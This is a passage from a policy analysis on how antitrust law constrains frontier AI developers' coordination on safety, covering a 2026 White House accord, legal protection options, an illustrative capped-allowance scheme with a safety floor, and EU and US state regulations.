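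Section 1 requires an agreement, so it does not cover the tacit collusion described in the previous section. American courts have held since the 1950s that companies may knowingly follow one another as long as they haven't agreed to. An open agreement to spend six months strengthening safeguards before the next model could therefore be illegal, even though companies could lawfully neglect safeguards together for years if they never agreed to. The European Commission punished an agreement not to exceed a legal standard, but it had evidence of meetings.

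### The White House accord

The government then brought the rivals together itself. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord. Gan's model of the AI race suggests that this accord would not slow the race. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

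Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing the commitments. The controls in the accord are meant to monitor each model's capabilities and alignment and to stop models from hacking other systems. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the developers were "moving together as one", wording that would probably concern an antitrust lawyer because it suggests coordination among competitors.

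Commentators disagreed about whether the companies could be trusted to police themselves. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) found the commitment a positive step in many ways, though it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

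In December the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, attended. The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| By the end of | What each of the six companies has committed to |
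|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated roadmap for building technical controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

Each company writes its own internal standards, and the published commitments don't specify how strict the minimum has to be. But the companies announce their roadmaps a month before the standards are due, so each can read the others' plans before settling its own standards. The timetable could work as an informal relative benchmark. It might embarrass a company with a weak roadmap into improving it, but a company with a strong one might notice that it could promise less without standing out.

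The accord carries little legal risk as it stands, because nobody has promised to hold back a product and every company remains free to do more than it promised. If the companies did agree to such limits, the presence of officials would not protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum*, a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol, the Supreme Court held that tacit approval by government employees gave no immunity.

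### Help short of an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and justified them on safety grounds. Another objected to weighing competition against safety at all, arguing that agencies lack the expertise and that companies would soon ask them to consider other social goals too.

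The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024 and opened a public inquiry on the subject in February 2026. In Lawfare, Felstead suggests that new guidelines should promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, told the agencies that the central issue is whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. Under that test, shared methods for detecting deceptive models would pass easily, but a joint limit on the pace of development would need a strong defence.

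The available options protect companies to very different degrees.

| Option | What it offers | Protection if customers sue |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | A general account of what the agencies consider lawful | None, though a judge may find them persuasive |
| Business review letter (Justice Department) or advisory opinion (FTC) | The agency's view of one plan that companies describe in advance | None |
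| Joint research venture registered under a 1984 law | Judgement by the rule of reason | Damages are no longer tripled |
| Standards body registered under a 2004 amendment to that law | The same treatment for the body itself | The member companies remain exposed |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Joint action that the government sponsors and monitors | A defence for conduct within the agreement |
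| A law that requires the conduct | No need for companies to agree among themselves | Nearly complete |

A business review letter suits a narrow plan, such as a shared database of jailbreaks. It states only whether the department currently intends to sue, so it would not have prevented the *Buist* case. State attorneys general could also still sue. A standards body could publish common tests and accept members from outside the leading group, which would address part of Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry. But it would struggle to limit how fast its members develop AI without conflicting with the rule against limiting output.

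The Defense Production Act comes closest to the mediation that Amodei requested. The president must first find a possible threat to national defence, and the attorney general must find that no less restrictive arrangement would work. Federal officials then run the meetings, and the antitrust agencies monitor them. The government used this procedure in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It is technically an antitrust exemption, but Congress has already passed it and it covers only what officials approve. An administration that dismissed the developers' request as "moat-digging" may not want to use it.

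A statute would avoid the problem, as Felstead argues, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring. Amodei has moved in this direction, proposing in a November essay legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Officials would set the limits, though companies could still lobby for easy ones.

### Telling more from less

Developers that coordinate on safety standards have to compare their safeguards, discuss costs and agree on dates, whether they want to raise the standards or keep them low. Attendance lists, calendars and even most of the minutes could look the same in either case.

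Suppose the five imaginary developers, with safety scores from 0.9 to 0.5, agree on a figure of 0.7, and each changes its score only if the agreement requires it. If the figure is a minimum, D and E rise to 0.7 and the average goes from 0.70 to 0.76. If it is a maximum, A and B fall to 0.7 and the average drops to 0.64. If all five agree to score exactly 0.7, the average stays at 0.70, so a regulator that watched only the average would not notice that the two safest developers had become less safe.

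An agreement's terms are therefore a better guide than its subject to whether it is a cartel. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give some protection to agreements on sustainability standards, provided that companies remain free to exceed the standard and exchange only the sensitive information they need to. The diesel carmakers would have met neither condition. A ban on advertising better results, like the one on recycling claims, is also hard to explain as an effort to raise standards. A common release date is harder to judge, because it could stop a careless company from releasing first or relieve every company of the pressure to introduce a new safeguard quickly.

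Even an agreement to exceed government requirements can attract an investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter fuel-economy targets than the federal government was planning to require. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry and closed it a few months later without taking action. The companies had made their commitments publicly to a state regulator, which made it much easier to see what they had agreed to.

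Nobody currently has all the information needed to tell the two kinds of agreement apart. Antitrust officials can demand emails and minutes, but they would struggle to judge whether a safeguard is as impractical as five companies claimed. Safety evaluators could judge that, especially with the employee-like access that Anthropic has begun to give them, but they cannot demand the rivals' messages to each other. A rival outside the agreement might have both kinds of information, as the suppliers of smog devices did, although it would have its own interest in complaining.

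The six companies are hiring auditors to check each company's controls. If all six adopted equally weak minimum standards, every company could pass its audit. An evaluator that worked inside several developers might notice that each had dropped the same safeguard in the same month. To act on this, the evaluator would need permission to compare confidential records across clients and a public authority to report to, and the accord provides neither.

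## Combining a relative benchmark with an absolute floor

A benchmark built only from developers' own results can fall if those results worsen, and an absolute floor gives developers no reason to exceed it, so a regulator may want to use both. The scheme below illustrates one way to combine them. Its numbers are invented, and no regulator uses it.

### Dividing a capped total

Suppose a regulator caps the total risk from frontier developers at C and gives each of the n developers a risk allowance. An equal split would give each one C/n. To reward safety, the regulator raises or lowers each share according to how the developer's safety score compares with the others':

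allowance of developer i = (C/n) × [1 + β(sᵢ − mᵢ)]

Here sᵢ is the developer's own score and mᵢ is the average score of the other developers. The regulator chooses β to make the reward stronger or weaker, and at β = 0 every developer gets an equal share.

The adjustments add up to zero, so the regulator always issues exactly C. If S is the sum of all the scores, the average score of developer i's competitors is (S − sᵢ)/(n − 1). Adding up these averages for all n developers gives (nS − S)/(n − 1) = S. The developers' own scores also add up to S, so the gaps cancel out, and any developer's gain equals the others' combined net loss.

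The table shows the formula's results for the five imaginary developers, with C = 100 and β = 1, first at their original scores and then with every score lowered by 0.3. For both sets of scores, it also shows the results if a developer scoring below 0.55 gets nothing and the regulator doesn't reissue its share.

| Developer | Score before | Allowance | Allowance with floor | Score after | Allowance | Allowance with floor |
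|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 25 | 25 | 0.6 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 0.8 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 |
| D | 0.6 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 0.3 | 17.5 | 0 |
| E | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 0.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Total issued | | 100 | 85 | | 100 | 25 |

Without the floor, the fall in safety changes nobody's allowance. Nobody can measure risk directly, so the regulator would have to count something observable, such as the computing power a developer uses to serve its customers. If it could count risk instead, the fall would do little harm, because less safe developers would use up their allowances sooner. Suppose each unit of computing power carries a risk of 1 minus the developer's score. The regulator issues 100 units both before and after the fall, but total risk rises from 27.5 to 57.5.

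Under the same assumption, total risk with the floor is 20 before the fall and 10 after it. This result depends on the regulator not reissuing the lost shares. If it gave them to the developers that passed, A would hold all 100 units after the fall, and the risk would be 40. Each developer would also profit whenever a rival failed. The American rules on toxic air pollution similarly add an absolute test to a relative one, though the absolute test came years later.

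The regulator also has to choose β. At β = 1, a developer that raises its score by 0.1 gains 2 units and each of the other four loses 0.5. At β = 4, the same improvement would earn it 8 units, and the original allowances would range from 40 units for A to 0 for E. But errors in today's scores would also have four times the effect. With the measurement error assumed earlier, a typical error would change an allowance by about 2 units at β = 1 and 9 at β = 4.

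### What each choice costs

Someone has to set the floor at 0.55, and nobody knows what chance of catastrophe that score represents. Developers understand the tests best but would gain from a low floor. A legislature has the authority to decide how much risk the public should bear, but it can't revise the floor every time the tests change. An agency that must publish its reasons is probably the least bad choice. Even a small change in the floor would matter a great deal, because raising it to 0.65 would shut out D as well as E and cut the total issued to 67.5.

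A developer can also miss a sharp floor through bad luck. With noisy scores, D would fall below 0.55 about three times in ten even though its true score is 0.6. The regulator could instead phase the allowance in, from nothing at 0.45 to the full amount at 0.65. D would then get about 13 units and E nearly 4, which is fairer to D but also lets E operate.

Developers could manipulate the comparator group. If A split into two companies that each scored 0.9, there would be six equal base shares, and the two companies would receive 20 units each, for a total of 40 instead of 25. A regulator would therefore have to treat affiliated companies as one. Equal shares also ignore size, so a developer with a billion users gets the same base share as one with a million. But if the regulator weights shares by size, the allowances can exceed the cap. Suppose it gives two developers base shares of 75 and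 25 units under a cap of 100, and still compares each only with the other. If the larger one scores 1 and the smaller one 0, the regulator issues 150 units. It would then have to scale the allowances back, which takes away part of the larger developer's reward.

Developers have more reason to lead if the regulator recalculates scores less often. A's extra 2 units for a better safeguard last only until its rivals copy the safeguard and the regulator scores everyone again. Quarterly scoring might leave A with the benefit for three months, and yearly scoring would leave it for a year. But after a year, most of the scores would describe models that the developers had already replaced. The regulator could instead set the shares yearly and check the floor whenever a developer releases a model, but this would require much more testing.

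The regulator's hardest decision would come after a general fall like the one in the table. Four of the five developers would have to stop, and their customers would want the floor lowered. If the regulator lowered it to 0.35, it would issue 67.5 units, and total risk would be about 33, up from 20 before the fall. If it kept the floor, A would be the only developer left in the market. A rule could let the regulator lower the floor temporarily, with published reasons and an expiry date, but developers that expected this would worry less about falling below it. The regulator could also apply the floor only to new models, which would be easier on customers but would leave the unsafe older models in use.

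A larger allowance rewards a developer only if the cap is tight. If each developer wanted only 15 units, none would care whether it got 20 or 25. Letting developers trade would give A a reason to earn units that it couldn't use itself, but the buyers would tend to be less safe. If A sold 5 units to D, the cap would still hold, but total risk would rise by 1.5.

A new entrant has no record to score, so the regulator could give it the average score, and therefore an equal share, until it has one. A sixth developer entering on those terms would cut A's allowance from 25 to about 21, so established developers would have a reason to keep newcomers out, perhaps by arguing for an expensive entry test. Holding back 10 units for entrants would avoid that conflict, but it would reduce everybody's allowance by a tenth in years when nobody enters.

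A developer outside the regulator's reach causes a different problem. If the regulator counted a careless foreign company's score in the average without controlling its allowance, every domestic company would look better by comparison. Adding a foreign company that scored 0.2 would increase the total allowance issued from 100 to 110. The regulator should leave it out of the average, but the risk it creates then falls outside the cap. Subtracting an estimate of that risk from C would shrink domestic developers' allowances, and they would complain, with some justification, that this gives their foreign rival an advantage.

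### Europe's "state of the art"

No existing law contains such a formula, but the European Union's rules come closest to combining its parts. The AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. The European think tank interface explains that specific rules go out of date before they take effect, while vague ones leave companies unsure what to do. The Act addresses this by requiring companies to meet the state of the art, which changes over time.

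*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the Code's final text, in which signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require them to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk at the time.

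Both definitions are relative benchmarks. A group of developers could keep best practice low by all accepting weak practices. Holding down the state of the art would be harder, because it includes research, which a university laboratory can advance without their consent. The Code also requires a company to update its report on a model if new developments "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" and undermine its earlier assessment, so a rival's better test can force a company to reassess a model it has already released.

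The stricter standard mostly covers how companies measure risk. Their tests, risk models and risk estimates must be at least state of the art, while their safeguards need only be "appropriate". Under the glossary, a company can meet that lower standard by following best practice where that is enough. This is a top-runner rule for methods, with no target year or score. It can improve the evidence a regulator would need to compare companies, but a company can use the best tests available and still have poor safeguards.

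A second provision lets a company treat its model as a "similarly safe or safer model" if it scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk in question. The model must also have no new way of causing serious harm and no known difference in its safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The company can then skip the usual testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk, and doesn't have to give them access to the model after release. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

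This provision resembles the French rule that a new railway must be at least as safe as an existing one. The company must know the reference model in detail, including its weights, so the reference will normally be one of the company's own models or an open one, seldom a rival's closed model. Because the test relies mainly on capability, a weak new model qualifies easily, but a flagship more capable than every earlier model can't qualify. The provision probably saves work on smaller models without helping a regulator compare the leading ones.

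Another provision allows protection to fall because of a competitor's actions. The Code's security commitments don't apply to a model less capable than "at least one model for which the parameters are publicly available for download". This makes sense for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption has no absolute floor, so if one company publishes the weights of a very capable model, the commitments stop applying to every weaker model.

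The Code has an absolute element, but each company writes its own. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk, explain how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable, add a safety margin, and proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do and promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory. One of its biological thresholds measures the help a model gives a novice against the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's later release can't make OpenAI's model look harmless. The lowest cyber tier, however, includes help equivalent to publicly available resources, which grow every year.

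In the illustration's terms, Europe has several private floors and no common score. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may shape global expectations as a minimum standard of practice. The AI Office, which oversees these rules for the European Commission, is better placed than most regulators to make comparisons, because signatories must send it their model reports almost entirely unredacted. As a modest step, it could name the benchmarks that companies should use when they claim a model is similarly safe. Their scores would then be comparable, though they would mostly measure capability.

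The number of companies covered could become a problem. The chairs who led the safety chapter's drafting assumed about 5 to 15 companies would face its obligations. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass that mark within a few years. They asked the Commission to keep the group small, to review the Code regularly, for example every two years, and to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. A review every two years would be too slow for a numerical floor, although the chairs also wanted a procedure for emergency updates.

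### California, New York and Illinois

The documents that the American state laws require companies to publish are becoming more alike. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine American and international schemes and finds that all require a safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some publication. Companies reporting on the same subjects are easier to compare, but they still choose their own tests and thresholds.

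California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This is a weak relative benchmark, because a company could comply by describing a modest approach. The law also encourages developers to make disclosures "consistent with, or superior to, industry best practices", but they are "not required" to do so (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, a copy of the statute in an archive of AI laws). The legislators found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice and that others lagged behind. They turned the leaders' practice into a legal minimum, as a top-runner rule would, but created no procedure for doing so again.

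SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model gives if people can already get it in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This usefully limits comparison with rivals, because a company relying on the exclusion can point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. New York and Illinois use the same wording.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without "a current disclosure statement filed" with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. The law applies to models operating even partly in New York, so it covers foreign developers with customers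 there.

The office has one power that might support a benchmark, which is its authority to make rules. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes this authority as broad. The statute lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements for information to facilitate safety and transparency". The office could plausibly ask every developer to report its existing test results in one format. Ordering them all to run the same new test would be a bolder reading, since the statute's examples are things like frameworks and information gathered after an incident. Nothing in the law clearly permits the office to turn the results into a minimum score.

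The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result, and it gets access to unredacted documents. Its report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied with the requirements of this Section" and assess the developer's internal controls. The main requirements are to have a framework and follow it, so a company can pass more easily if its framework demands little. The law also requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, which would make them easier to compare.

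| Authority | What it can already do | What it lacks for a capped scheme with a floor |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and its AI Office | Read unredacted reports and, under the AI Act, order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A common safety score, a common floor, and authority to divide a total among companies |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Collect reports of incidents and of risks from internal use; seek penalties of up to $1 million | Power to set a safety level or hold back a model; its public reports on incidents must be anonymised and aggregated |
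| New York's new office and attorney general | Write reporting rules; seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Power to refuse a company's disclosure statement because its models are unsafe |
| Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Obtain audit reports, with redactions; seek the same penalties as New York | A score in the audit, and any consequence for a company that complies with a weak framework |

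Legislators have considered stronger requirements and dropped them. According to CSIS, the early version of New York's bill and a draft of California's SB 53 required outside evaluation, but both states removed the requirement. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills it examined from California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

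Someone would also have to produce the scores. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as their auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system. Licensing could let the government require every verifier to use the same tests, though developers would still choose their verifier and might prefer a lenient one. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could accept it in place of its own law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must designate federal rules that are at least substantially equivalent on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and independent audits.

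CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block people who weren't US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The same month, the White House set up a voluntary framework for testing models before release. Neither measure depends on how a developer's safety compares with its rivals'.
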